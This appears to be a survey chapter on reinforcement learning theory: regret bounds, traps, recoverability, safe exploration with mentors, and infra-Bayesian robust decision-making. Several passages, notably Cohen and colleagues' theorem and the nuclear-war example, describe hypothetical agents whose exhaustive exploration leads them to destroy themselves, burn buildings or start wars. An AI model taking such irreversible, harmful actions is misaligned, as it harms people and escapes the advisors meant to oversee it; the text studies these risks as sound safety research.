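The right prior can make Thompson sampling act almost like AIXI. In some classes, including the one AIXI uses, the Bayesian mixture is itself one of the environments. If a designer gives the mixture a prior weight of 0.99, that weight never changes, so Thompson sampling follows the Bayes-optimal policy about 99% of the time. It remains asymptotically optimal in mean, but its early behavior depends on the prior almost as much as AIXI's does. Cohen and colleagues give an even more extreme example, an agent that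 destroys itself on the first step. This agent is asymptotically optimal because no later action could earn it any reward.

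## Which classes of environment can be learned, and at what risk

An agent that destroys itself on the first step can be asymptotically optimal, but its regret is very large. Theorists usually call a class of environments learnable if one policy has sublinear regret in every environment of the class. The class of all computable environments is not learnable, and a two-button example proves this.

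### Two buttons

A robot has to press one of two unmarked buttons on its first day. In environment X, button A leads to a reward of 1 every day forever, and button B leads to a reward of 0 every day forever. In environment Y, the rewards are swapped. The robot cannot tell which environment it is in before it presses a button.

Let $p$ be the probability that the robot's policy presses A. The best policy for either environment earns $m$ over $m$ days, so the robot's regret is $(1-p)m$ in X and $pm$ in Y. These add up to $m$, so at least one is $m/2$ or more. Over 1,000 days, the robot loses at least 500 in one of the environments, whatever policy the designer chose. Short programs describe both environments, so both belong to the class of all computable environments. No policy therefore has sublinear regret throughout that class.

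The wrong button is a trap. The robot learns which button was right only when it can no longer use the information. People are a common source of traps because they remember what the robot did. A customer who has watched the robot crush a parcel may never order again, and the robot can't erase that memory and try a gentler grip.

Whether a situation counts as a trap depends partly on how the designer divides up the uncertainty. Suppose there is only one environment, in which a fair coin decides on the first day which button is good. Even a policy designed with full knowledge of this environment earns only $m/2$ on average. Every policy therefore has zero regret, because regret includes only losses from not knowing the environment, not losses from chance within it. Yet the robot's prospects are the same as they were with equal weights on X and Y.

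### MDPs in which the agent can always get back

The standard results for MDPs rule out traps by assuming a finite diameter $D$, which is the average number of steps the fastest policy takes to get between the two states that are farthest apart.

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, analyzed an algorithm called UCRL2 that needs to know only the number of states $S$ and the number of actions $A$. Among all MDPs that are statistically plausible given the data so far, it picks the one with the highest achievable average reward and follows the best policy for that MDP. Theorists call this strategy "optimism in the face of uncertainty." The agent either earns the reward it expected or gathers data that shrink the set of plausible MDPs. It recalculates its policy when the number of times it has taken some action in some state has doubled since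 the last calculation.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret of UCRL2 over $m$ steps is at most

$$34\,DS\sqrt{A\,m\log\frac{m}{\delta}}.$$

For a building with 20 states, 10 actions and a diameter of 30, and with $\delta = 0.05$, the bound exceeds $m$, the most that any agent could lose, until about 119 billion steps have passed. Getting the average loss down to at most 0.1 per step takes about 29 trillion steps by Jaksch and colleagues' formula, or over 900,000 years at one decision per second. They also prove that for any algorithm, some MDP of this size causes an expected regret of at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAm}$, which is only about 1,160 over a million steps. The regret for the hardest building of this size lies somewhere between the upper and lower bounds.

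Later work has narrowed the gap. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) replaces the diameter with the "span," the largest difference in long-run total reward between starting in one state and starting in another. A storeroom that takes 1,000 steps to reach but only one to leave, and contains nothing useful, makes the diameter at least 1,000 but hardly affects the span. The main bounds are listed below without constants and logarithms, with their values for the example building if its span is 5.

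| Algorithm | Regret bound | Example building | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 (2010) | $DS\sqrt{Am}$ | $1{,}897\sqrt{m}$ | |
| UCRL2B (2020) | $S\sqrt{DAm}$ | $346\sqrt{m}$ | |
| EBF (2019) | $\sqrt{\text{span}\cdot SAm}$ | $32\sqrt{m}$ | Needs to know the span; no efficient way to run it |
| PMEVI-DT (2024) | $\sqrt{\text{span}\cdot SAm}$ | $32\sqrt{m}$ | |

Boone and Zhang's algorithm, PMEVI-DT, runs in polynomial time without knowing the span in advance, and its bound matches the best that any algorithm can achieve, up to logarithmic factors. The match holds only in the very long run, because the full bound has a second term that grows like $m^{9/20}$ and has a much larger factor in front. For the example building, this term stays larger than the first until roughly $10^{79}$ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

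UCRL2 also tolerates a limited number of changes to the building's rules. If the algorithm restarts on a suitable schedule, its regret grows like $m^{2/3}$, which is still sublinear. The number of states is a more serious obstacle. A building with 30 doors, each open or closed, has over a billion states, so a bound that grows with $S$ or even $\sqrt{S}$ guarantees very little. A useful theory for realistic environments would have to exploit their structure, for example that most doors work the same way.

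### When an agent can recover from its mistakes

Outside MDPs, an agent may never see the same state twice, so the diameter is no longer a suitable measure. Leike and colleagues use a weaker condition called recoverability. An environment $\nu$ is recoverable if

$$\sup_{\pi}\left|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\nu}_{\nu}\big[V^*_\nu(h_{<t})\big]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\big[V^*_\nu(h_{<t})\big]\right|\to 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty,$$

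where $\pi^*_\nu$ is the optimal policy. The first term is the best value available at step $t$ to an agent that has acted optimally so far. The second is the best value available to one that has followed some other policy $\pi$ and now switches to the optimal one. The condition requires the difference to vanish even for the worst $\pi$.

Leike and colleagues prove that in a recoverable environment, every policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret. The discount weights must be positive and never increase, and the effective horizon must grow more slowly than the agent's age. The proof combines three facts:

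1. By recoverability, the agent's own past leaves it in nearly as good a position as any competitor's past would have.
2. By asymptotic optimality, the agent does nearly as well as possible from that position, so its expected discounted reward eventually falls at most a small $\varepsilon$ short of any competitor's.
3. If this is true from step $t_0$ on, the undiscounted loss over $m$ steps is at most $t_0$ for the early steps, plus $\varepsilon$ for each later step, plus slightly more than one effective horizon.

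With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $t_0 = 10{,}000$, this comes to about 60,000 over a million steps, or 6%. The theorem gives no way to calculate $t_0$, so it guarantees sublinear regret but no particular rate. The theorem applies to Thompson sampling, which is asymptotically optimal in mean in any countable class.

Recoverability is a much stronger requirement than it seems when the discount is geometric. Suppose a robot can get stuck in a basement and needs ten days without reward to climb out. With $\gamma = 0.9$, those ten days account for 65% of the remaining discount weight, whether the robot gets stuck on day 100 or day 1,000,000. The environment is therefore not recoverable, even though the robot can always get out. With the discount weight $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$, the horizon grows slowly, and the ten days account for about 39% of the remaining weight on day 100, 5%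 on day 10,000 and 0.5% on day 1,000,000. Under such a discount, every weakly communicating POMDP with finitely many states is recoverable.

In an environment that is not recoverable, even the optimal policy can have linear regret, because it maximizes discounted reward and regret is not discounted. Suppose one job pays 1 a day for ten days and leaves the robot unable to earn anything afterward, while another pays 0.6 a day forever. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first job has the higher value, 0.65 compared with 0.6. Over 1,000 days, however, a robot that takes the first job earns 10, while one that takes the second earns 600.

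### Counting the mistakes in a finite class

Leike and colleagues' theorem applies to very large classes but gives no rate of convergence. In *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013) derive an explicit sample complexity by assuming that the true environment is one of $N$ known candidates, which can otherwise be arbitrary. A policy's sample complexity is a limit, valid with high probability, on the number of steps at which its value is more than $\varepsilon$ below the best value still available.

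Their algorithm, MERL, can't estimate the probability of each transition by counting, because a history never repeats. It compares predicted rewards with actual ones:

1. Among the candidates that remain, find the two that disagree most about the value of some candidate's optimal policy.
2. If they disagree by more than $\varepsilon/4$, follow that policy for a fixed number of steps and record how far the actual reward falls from each prediction.
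3. Otherwise, take one action from the optimal policy of the first remaining candidate, which must be nearly optimal because all the candidates nearly agree.
4. Eliminate a candidate when its accumulated errors are too large to be bad luck.

The sample complexity of MERL is at most about

$$\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}$$

steps, up to constants and logarithms. Lattimore and colleagues measure value without dividing by the total discount weight, so a gap of 0.05 on the scale from 0 to 1 corresponds to $\varepsilon = 0.5$ when $\gamma = 0.9$. For 1,000 candidates, the formula then gives 4 million steps. In some classes no algorithm can do much better.

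The factor $N$ is a large difference between acting and predicting. A predictor that starts with equal weights on $N$ deterministic sequences makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes, or about ten for 1,000 sequences. An agent may have to test the candidate environments one by one, because an action may reveal nothing about most of them. For an infinite class, $N$ can be the number of groups needed to cover the class, where each policy has nearly the same value in every environment in a group. No finite number of such groups covers the class of all computable environments, and no algorithm has a finite bound for that class.

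Lattimore and colleagues point out a flaw in sample complexity as a criterion. In the two-button example, a robot that presses the wrong button is suboptimal for exactly one step, because after that no policy could do better. Its sample complexity is therefore only 1, although its regret is $m$. In some classes, the policy with the lowest sample complexity would go straight into a trap. They note that MERL doesn't behave this way.

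The number of candidates is also a crude measure of difficulty, because one observation can eliminate many. In 2021 Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced the decision-estimation coefficient, which measures how much reward an agent must give up to learn. Suppose the agent has a current estimate of the environment and draws its next policy from some distribution. For each environment in the class, take the expected loss in reward and subtract a constant $\lambda$ times the information gained, which is the squared Hellinger distance between the outcome distributions under that environment and under the estimate. The agent chooses the policy distribution that minimizes the largest value of this difference across the class. The coefficient is the largest such minimum over all estimates.

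The delivery robot's two buildings illustrate the calculation. Suppose the robot estimates that the elevator is faulty, and let $\lambda = 1$. The best choice is to ride with probability 0.3. If the elevator is faulty, the robot loses 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 on average. If the elevator is reliable, the robot loses 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 but gains 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 in information, for a net loss of 0.09. Riding more often would lose too much if the elevator is faulty, and riding less often would make the robot take too long to learn that the elevator works if it is reliable.

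Foster and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on regret in terms of this coefficient, but the bounds don't always match. In a class with a low coefficient, an agent can be badly wrong only while it is learning quickly. The framework assumes each round starts afresh, as when a game restarts, so it doesn't cover traps that last beyond a round.

### The password game

Even without traps, environments with short descriptions can be hard to learn. A universal predictor makes at most $K$ wrong guesses on a deterministic sequence with a $K$-bit program, but a simple game with a password shows that no agent can guarantee regret that grows only polynomially with the length of the environment's description and with the diameter, and more slowly than $m$.

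A robot stands at a locked door that has a keypad with two buttons, 0 and 1. Opening the door takes a 20-digit password. After a wrong password, the lock resets and the robot starts again. After the right password, the robot earns a reward of 1 at every step until it chooses to leave and restart. It earns nothing anywhere else. The environment has no traps, since a robot that knows the password can get from any state to any other in about 20 steps.

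The description is also short, consisting of the rules of the lock, which are the same for every password, and 20 bits for the password. But there are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible passwords, and a failed attempt eliminates only one. If all passwords are equally likely, the robot needs about 524,000 attempts on average and over a million in the worst case. At 20 steps per attempt, the average is about 10.5 million steps without reward. Each additional digit adds one bit to the description and one step to the diameter but doubles the number of attempts.

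A predictor doesn't have this difficulty, because watching someone else open the door once shows it all 20 digits, and it can have guessed at most 20 of them wrong. When the agent's own attempt fails, it loses the whole reward and learns almost nothing, because the lock doesn't reveal which digits were wrong. This is why the decision-estimation coefficient is high. The result is consistent with the MDP bounds because the lock has about a million states, one for each sequence of digits entered so far.

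No method could find a random password faster than brute force, so one proposal is to change the guarantee. Theorists can split a description into structured information, such as the rules of the lock, and random information, such as the password. A regret bound could then grow polynomially with the structured part and exponentially only with the random part. This would fit the intuition that an intelligent agent can still take a long time to find a password. But nobody has proved such a bound, and it would not speed up the search for real passwords, rare chemical reactions or other rare targets.

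### Why thorough exploration ends in destruction

In a dangerous environment, the exploring agents of the previous section risk destroying themselves, which is a worse problem than slowness. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent eventually causes every event that remains within its reach, including its own destruction.

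The proof assumes that the agent is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. It also assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven," meaning that the agent's value never gets arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1.

First, to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, the agent must carry out every computable plan of any fixed length infinitely often, from every recognizable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose it has driven to the edge of the roof 50 times and never does so again, although it has the opportunity every day. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has experienced but gives the maximum reward forever after the 51st visit. The agent would miss this reward, so it would not be asymptotically optimal in that environment. The same reasoning applies to every later visit.

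Second, risk accumulates with repetition. If each visit to the edge carries at least a 1% risk of a fatal fall, the chance of surviving 500 visits is at most $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. With infinitely many visits, the chance of surviving is zero.

An agent can avoid this only if the event becomes inaccessible, meaning that after some time the agent no longer has recurring opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if it has lost the ability to destroy itself, because people and advanced machines in the real world normally have many ways to do so. That label is an interpretation and can be too harsh. For example, a high fence around the roof takes away one of the robot's ways of destroying itself but hardly any useful ability. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an event can become inaccessible for reasons that have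 little to do with incapacity.

A similar result holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, but it concerns events that the agent has the opportunity to cause during a positive fraction of its life. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything, even if the true environment contains a heaven. The theorem does not specify when the destruction happens, so it might come long after the agent's useful life. The theorem also covers harm to others, since the event could be a fire that destroys the building.

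The result depends on treating every computable environment as a real possibility, including those that reward the 51st visit to the edge. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing out. AIXI can likewise stop exploring when the risk no longer seems worth taking. Cohen and colleagues find this reasonable given their theorem, although it keeps AIXI from being asymptotically optimal.

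### Learning from someone who knows the traps

If the agent can't explore safely by itself, someone else can choose its exploratory actions. Vanessa Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning does this for MDPs with finitely many states. The agent sometimes hands control to an advisor, and it takes an action in a state only if it has seen the advisor take it there. With the two buttons, it would wait for the advisor to press one and then copy the choice. According to Cohen and colleagues, the agent's regret is finite if the advisor never enters a trap and always has some chance of picking the best action.

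Copying actions state by state is impossible when states never repeat. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose an agent called Mentee for general computable environments. It starts with priors over environments and over its mentor's possible policies. The more it expects to learn from the mentor's choices, the more likely it is to defer to the mentor. Otherwise it takes the action that maximizes expected reward. If its horizon is bounded and the mentor's true policy is among its hypotheses, its value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability that it defers goes to zero. In a simple test environment with a trap and a weak mentor, Mentee outperformed both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents.

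Mentee's guarantee is much weaker than Kosoy's because it covers only reaching the mentor's level, but it holds even if the mentor never finds the best action. In both methods, the advisor acts instead of approving the agent's plans. Cohen and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that people avoid many dangerous sequences of actions simply because the sequences are complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognize the danger if a machine proposed one.

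A critic of delegative learning doubts that a suitable advisor exists once the agent does things people don't understand. If an AI is halfway through building a nuclear reactor and hands control to someone who knows nothing about reactors, that person's next action may be neither safe nor useful. A defender suggests that the advisor keep a diary of the reasoning behind each action. The agent, which imitates the advisor, would then have to keep one too, and the advisor could read it before taking over. The critic answers that this amounts to requiring a transparent AI, which is an unsolved problem. The defender accepts the comparison but argues that the learning method would produce transparency without anyone having to add it separately.

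The diary helps only if the explanations are honest and the advisor can follow them. The advisor must also be ready to take over at any moment, which is unrealistic for an agent that makes many decisions a second. And no diary can test a prediction about the distant future. The defender concedes that where traps rule out testing, the agent has to rely on human judgment.

### Is the real world forgiving?

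An advisor must have learned about the traps somehow. Children learn from their parents and parents from earlier generations, but nobody advised humanity as a whole. One explanation, developed within the learning-theoretic agenda, is that the world is fairly forgiving. One person or small group can seldom lead everyone into a trap, and large numbers of people seldom try the same unusual thing at once. Human history would then resemble a game in which each life is one round and the survivors pass on what they learned. In billions of years, evolution has likewise never produced a gene that wiped out all life.

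The objection is that this record looks good only in aggregate. Most species have died out, and a disaster that killed 99% of humanity would still be terrible even if the survivors could rebuild. People also avoid some traps by thinking ahead, as they must with nuclear war, because no one could learn to prevent it by trial and error.

Defenders reply that "learning" in this theory includes thinking, so an agent that already has strong evidence against nuclear war has no need to test it. But whether the agent avoids the test depends on its algorithm. Suppose a Thompson sampling agent gives a weight of 5% to the hypothesis that a nuclear war would be beneficial, perhaps because it would eliminate other dangerous technologies. The agent would then start a war with a probability of 5% in each period. If the weight stayed the same, the chance of a war within 20 periods would be 64%. Defenders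 hope for an algorithm that sets aside any hypothesis under which its initial cautious policy would be disastrous, but they have not turned this idea into a theorem.

A more careful version of the assumption is that an agent can learn about dangers in stages, with fairly safe experience at each stage teaching it enough to recognize the traps of the next. This is plausible because the same physical laws apply everywhere, most effects of an action stay local and fade, and small systems often behave like large ones. An engineer can therefore test an elevator with sandbags before anyone rides in it. These regularities would not help an agent facing the two buttons, because it has no harmless way to test them. The assumption is also hard to state without circularity, because saying that the agent knows enough before it meets each trap comes close to saying that the class is learnable.

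The historical evidence for a forgiving world is weaker than it looks, because anyone alive to examine it would find that no trap had ended humanity, however dangerous the world is. The argument also assumes that small groups have little destructive power, which new technology can change.

### Giving up the guarantee

Some critics would keep both button environments but drop the requirement of low regret in each. In their view, the agent should maximize expected reward under a good prior, as AIXI does. With weights of 0.6 on X and 0.4 on Y, such an agent presses A, with a 40% chance of permanent loss. No policy has a higher expected reward, so it is hard to see what more a designer could ask of the agent. The agent also avoids a strange experiment if its prior gives enough weight to the possibility that the experiment is fatal.

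Researchers who want guarantees for each environment have two main objections, one of which is computational. When traps are possible, finding the Bayes-optimal policy is intractable even for a few deterministic MDPs with few states each. Without traps, Thompson sampling can come close to the Bayes-optimal value with a reasonable amount of computation as the discount factor approaches 1.

The other objection is that a good average over imagined worlds doesn't explain success in this one. An agent whose prior contains the simple hypothesis "raising the left arm leads to hell" may never raise its left arm, as with AIXI under the dogmatic prior. People have often been bolder. Early experimenters with electricity and chemical reactions knew too little physics to be sure they wouldn't cause a catastrophe, and if they had waited for certainty, they would have learned very little. On this view,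 intelligence includes some optimism about the unknown.

Critics answer that evolution selected priors that suit this world, though they concede that this doesn't explain why a simple prior works so well in it. They doubt that the real world is forgiving enough for an algorithm that is safe only in forgiving environments, so they still would not let such an algorithm make large decisions in it.

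## Environments that match none of the agent's hypotheses

Nearly every guarantee so far requires the true environment to be one of the agent's hypotheses. A designer can ensure this when the environment is a maze or a toy building, but not when the agent is a robot that works among people.

### Why the true environment is missing

An agent has to run a hypothesis to predict with it, and run it many times to plan. Each hypothesis must therefore need less memory and time than the agent has. The world exceeds this limit because it contains the agent and everything else. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) adds that an exact description of the real world as an MDP would have an astronomically large number of states. AIXI has unlimited computing power, but it considers only computable hypotheses, and a world that contains another AIXI is not computable.

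Bayesian updating can go wrong even when one of the robot's hypotheses recommends the right action every day, which none did for the robot that rode on weekends. Suppose the robot notices each day whether the lobby is busy.

| | Elevator works | Lobby is busy | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1: reliable building | 80% | 90% | Elevator |
| Hypothesis 2: faulty building | 20% | 50% | Stairs |
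| True building | 40% | 90% | Stairs |

In ten typical days of riding, the elevator works four times and fails six times, which divides the odds in favor of the reliable building by 16. The lobby is busy nine times and quiet once, which multiplies them by about 40. Together, these observations multiply the odds by about 2.5 every ten days, and by nearly 9,000 over 100 days. The robot rides every day and earns 0.4 on average instead of 0.5. Taking the stairs for a while wouldn't help, because the robot would still see the busy lobby but no longer see the elevator fail.

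The robot has applied Bayes' rule correctly. With enough data, the rule favors the hypothesis with the smallest relative entropy from the truth. That relative entropy takes into account everything the agent observes, whether or not it affects the reward. The bound on prediction loss guarantees that the robot predicts its percepts about as well as the better of its two hypotheses does, but it doesn't cover how well the robot acts.

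### The big world hypothesis

In 2024 Javed and Sutton proposed the "big world hypothesis," that the world is bigger than the agent. The agent may lack the capacity to learn the best fixed policy, and should instead keep adjusting an approximate one to recent experience, an approach called tracking.

Suppose the elevator works 90% of the time in odd months and 10% in even months, and the robot can see from the stairs whether the elevator is running. The robot has one bit of memory, so it can't keep a calendar. Always riding and always taking the stairs both earn an average of 0.5 a day. If the robot rides whenever the elevator ran the day before and otherwise takes the stairs, it earns about 0.86 a day in odd months and 0.46 in even ones. It averages 0.66 even though it never learns the monthly pattern.

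Researchers have usually modeled big worlds by imposing a limit on the agent's memory, computation or energy. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh et al., 2025) instead derives the limit from the agent's place in the world. Its environment applies the same local rule everywhere and can run any program, as Conway's Game of Life can. The agent is a finite patch of this environment, with some cells for input, some for output and the rest for its internal state. The paper proves that such an agent faces a POMDP with infinitely many states. An agent with ten binary cells for its internal state, for example, has only 1,024 possible internal states. Without new input, it must repeat itself within 1,024 steps, so it can't generate a pattern that takes longer to repeat. Every finite patch has such a limit, though the limit is higher for larger patches.

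They also propose a measure called interactivity. Let $b$ be the agent's behavior, meaning its sequence of inputs and outputs. Its interactivity over the next $T$ steps is

$$\mathbb{I}_T = K(b_{t:t+T-1}) - K(b_{t:t+T-1}\mid b_{0:t-1}),$$

where the second term is the length of the shortest program that produces the future behavior when given the past behavior as input. An agent that always repeats one action has low interactivity because both terms are small. An agent that flips coins also has low interactivity, because both terms are large and nearly equal. The measure is high when the behavior is complex but the agent's past makes it predictable. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest achievable interactivity grows in proportion to the agent's capacity.

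Nobody can compute $K$, so their experiment used prediction errors instead. It compared a predictor frozen at the current moment with a copy that kept learning, and defined interactivity as the difference between their errors. There was no outside environment, so a neural network received only its own previous output and produced a vector of 1,000 numbers at each step. It was trained to produce outputs that the learning predictor could predict and the frozen one could not. Networks with only linear layers continued to do this by producing slowly changing waves, and they did better when they were wider and especially when they were deeper. Networks with ReLU units, a standard nonlinear component, soon produced outputs with no predictable structure. Lewandowski and colleagues warn that unstable training may partly explain the failure, because each update had to pass through the equivalent of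 up to 40 layers.

The paper also proves that an agent seeking interactivity does worse if it stops learning. For the predictor, this is true almost by definition, because the score measures the benefit of continued learning and is zero for a frozen predictor. The measure also ignores reward. The paper's case that constant adaptation is the best use of limited capacity is therefore weaker than its case that every agent is smaller than its world. In the example with alternating months, tracking helps only because yesterday's elevator is a good guide to today's.

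### Hypotheses that leave something open

Another response is to stop requiring a hypothesis to describe the whole environment. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is based on this idea. An incomplete hypothesis might be that the elevator works at least 80% of the time on weekdays, with no claim about weekends. This hypothesis is true of the elevator that runs every weekday and never on weekends.

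The agent judges each policy by its worst case under the hypothesis. Riding on a weekday guarantees an expected reward of 0.8, and riding on a weekend guarantees nothing, so the robot rides on weekdays and takes the stairs on weekends. It earns 6 a week, while the robot that was sure it was in the reliable building earned 5.

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, develops the theory for repeated decisions. A hypothesis $M$ assigns to each action $a$ a set $M(a)$ of probability distributions over outcomes. In each round, an imaginary opponent called "nature" may pick any distribution in the set, and its choice may depend on the whole history. The guaranteed reward of the action is

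$$f^{M}(a) = \min_{\mu\in M(a)} \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\mu}\big[r(a,o)\big].$$

The sets are convex, meaning they contain every weighted average of their members. Including these averages doesn't change the minimum expected reward, because an average of two distributions can't give a lower expected reward than the worse of the two.

Kosoy motivates the worst-case rule with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually pay less for a bet with a \$100 prize on the second urn than on the first, whichever color they bet on. No single probability explains this, because a chance of red below 50% means a chance of black above 50%. A range of probabilities can explain it. If the chance of red lies anywhere between 40% and 60%, a bet on either color is worth \$40 in the worst case, compared with \$50 for the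 first urn.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) works out a case with two actions. In the delivery robot's version, the left elevator works with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the right one with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism resets both probabilities every day. The guaranteed rewards are 0.3 and 0.4, so the robot always takes the right elevator. Even a long run of good days on the left wouldn't change this, because the mechanism could lower the left elevator's probability as soon as the robot switched.

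A Bayesian robot has to add a prior over the possible probabilities. Some priors lead it to choose the left elevator, but Aryal and colleagues note that a uniform prior favors the right one, as the worst-case approach does. The two approaches disagree if the robot can also take stairs worth 0.5. With a uniform prior, the right elevator is worth 0.6, so the Bayesian robot rides it. The worst-case robot takes the stairs, which avoids a possible loss of 0.1 a day but gives up a possible gain of 0.3.

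### Learning which guarantee holds

The robot in that example had only one hypothesis, so it had nothing to learn. With a class of hypotheses, the agent tries to do as well as if it had known from the start which one was true, but not what nature would choose within it. Its regret under hypothesis $M$ over $m$ rounds is

$$R_m(\pi, M) = \max_{\theta\,\models\, M}\left(m\cdot\max_a f^{M}(a) - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\right]\right),$$

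where $\theta \models M$ means that environment $\theta$ is consistent with $M$. Learning means keeping this regret sublinear for every hypothesis in the class.

Suppose the robot has two hypotheses about a single elevator. In a maintained building, the elevator works with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9 each day, so the best action is to ride, which guarantees 0.6. In a neglected building, the probability can be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, so the best action is to take the stairs, which guarantees 0.5. The robot will work for 10,000 days. It rides until its total reward falls more than 200 short of 0.6 per ride, and takes the stairs from then on.

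- If the building is maintained, the chance that bad luck ever makes the robot give up is at most about 1 in 3,000. The expected regret is then at most about 0.3.
- If the building is neglected, the robot can lose at most about 167 compared with always taking the stairs, however the elevator behaves. To lose more, it would have to keep riding after its reward had fallen below the limit.

An allowance that grows slightly faster than $\sqrt{m}$ keeps the regret sublinear for any number of days $m$. The robot never needs a model of how or why the elevator's reliability varies. Both hypotheses can be true at once, as when the elevator works 70% of the time, and the robot then rides every day and earns 0.7. Appel and Kosoy make the same point in general: an agent with low regret under every hypothesis earns, on average, at least about as much as the best guarantee that any true hypothesis gives.

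### A small game in place of a large world

An incomplete hypothesis turns planning into a zero-sum game between the agent and nature. Even in a complex world, this game can be very small. Suppose a crowd blocks one of two elevators every morning. Which one depends on people's appointments, moods and conversations, and no robot could model all of these. But a robot can still treat the crowd as an opponent with two moves, blocking the left elevator or blocking the right one.

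A ride in a free elevator earns 1, a ride in a blocked one earns 0.4, and the stairs earn 0.5. Always choosing the same elevator guarantees only 0.4. If the robot flips a fair coin to choose an elevator, it expects (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7 whichever one the crowd blocks. This guarantee holds for every crowd, friendly or hostile, that doesn't know how the coin landed. Imagining an opponent is just a way to cover all these cases at once. Randomizing can be strictly better for a worst-case agent, though a Bayesian agent never needs to do it.

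The same idea works for sequences of decisions. In a robust MDP, each action in each state has a set of possible distributions over the next state and reward, and nature picks one. Appel and Kosoy note that this is equivalent to a two-player game with states. The agent can plan backward from the last step, as in an ordinary MDP, but at each step it also takes the minimum over nature's choices. The computation needed depends on how many states the hypothesis distinguishes rather than how many the world has.

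Kosoy's example is a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. Residents of one neighborhood drive to the beach or the cinema, and a third road crosses both routes. A hypothesis consists of two numbers, the expected total of beach and cinema trips and the expected number of trips on the third road. It doesn't specify how the leisure trips split between the beach and the cinema, which may depend on the weather, the films or even the traffic lights. The algorithm has to learn only the two numbers to find the timing that minimizes waiting times under the worst split.

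### Updating without abandoning the plan

Worst-case planners have a problem that Bayesian ones don't. A plan that was best at the start can stop looking best halfway through, even if nothing unexpected has happened. Suppose a light shows green or red each morning with equal probability. The robot chooses between the elevator and the stairs only if it is green. There are two possible environments, with these rewards:

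| | Green, elevator | Green, stairs | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment A | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Environment B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Before the light comes on, the plan to ride on green has an expected reward of 0.5 in both environments. The plan to take the stairs on green has an expected reward of 0.25 in A and 0.75 in B, so it guarantees only 0.25. The robot therefore plans to ride. If the light turns green and the robot then ignores the red case, riding guarantees 0 and taking the stairs guarantees 0.5, so the robot abandons its plan.

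Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this by keeping two numbers for each environment. The scale $\lambda$ is the probability, in that environment, of what the agent has seen, and the offset $b$ is the expected reward from the cases that did not occur. An action's value is then $b$ plus $\lambda$ times its expected reward. After the green light, A has $\lambda = 0.5$ and $b = 0$, while B has $\lambda = 0.5$ and $b = 0.5$. Riding is worth 0.5 in both environments, but the stairs are worth only 0.25 in A, so the robot keeps to its plan.

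An agent can combine worst-case reasoning with a prior by taking the worst case within each hypothesis and averaging across hypotheses. If every hypothesis contains a single environment, the method reduces to Bayes' rule. Aryal and colleagues confirmed this in four bandit problems, where their infra-Bayesian agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian one.

### What the regret bounds cover

Kosoy's algorithm keeps the hypotheses that fit the data and picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward, which is the reward its best action earns in the worst case that hypothesis allows. It repeats that action until the average outcome rules out enough of the other hypotheses. The main bounds below omit logarithms and factors that depend on the geometry of the problem.

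| Source | Setting | Regret over $m$ rounds | Fast algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Linear bandits with $Z$ unknown parameters | $Z^2\sqrt{m}$ | Not shown |
| Appel and Kosoy | The same | $Z\sqrt{m}$ | Not shown |
| Appel and Kosoy | Robust MDPs, in episodes of $H$ steps | $H\sqrt{S^3Am}$ | No |

In the linear bandits, each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the expected outcome must satisfy. The number of actions doesn't appear in these bounds and can be infinite. Kosoy reports that the bounds are often poor when the hypotheses are instead inequalities, such as "this action earns at least 0.6," and the agent sees only its reward. The example with the maintained and neglected buildings was easy because it had only two actions and two hypotheses.

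Appel and Kosoy extend the decision-estimation coefficient, which measures how much reward an agent must give up to learn, to incomplete hypotheses. Their agent makes predictions with a simulated betting market that has one bettor for each hypothesis. If a hypothesis is true, its bettor profits on average when the market's odds stray from what the hypothesis allows. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant whatever happens. If the odds kept violating a true hypothesis, its bettor would end up with more than that total, which is impossible. With 1,000 hypotheses, the total squared error relative to a true hypothesis is at most about 10.6 with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of rounds.

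Their bound for robust MDPs improves on an earlier one that grows like $m^{2/3}$, but only in the long run. If both use the same scale for rewards, the new bound is smaller once $m$ exceeds $S^7A$. For a building with 20 states and 10 actions, this takes about 13 billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Like the bounds that use the original coefficient, the new bound doesn't cover traps that last beyond an episode.

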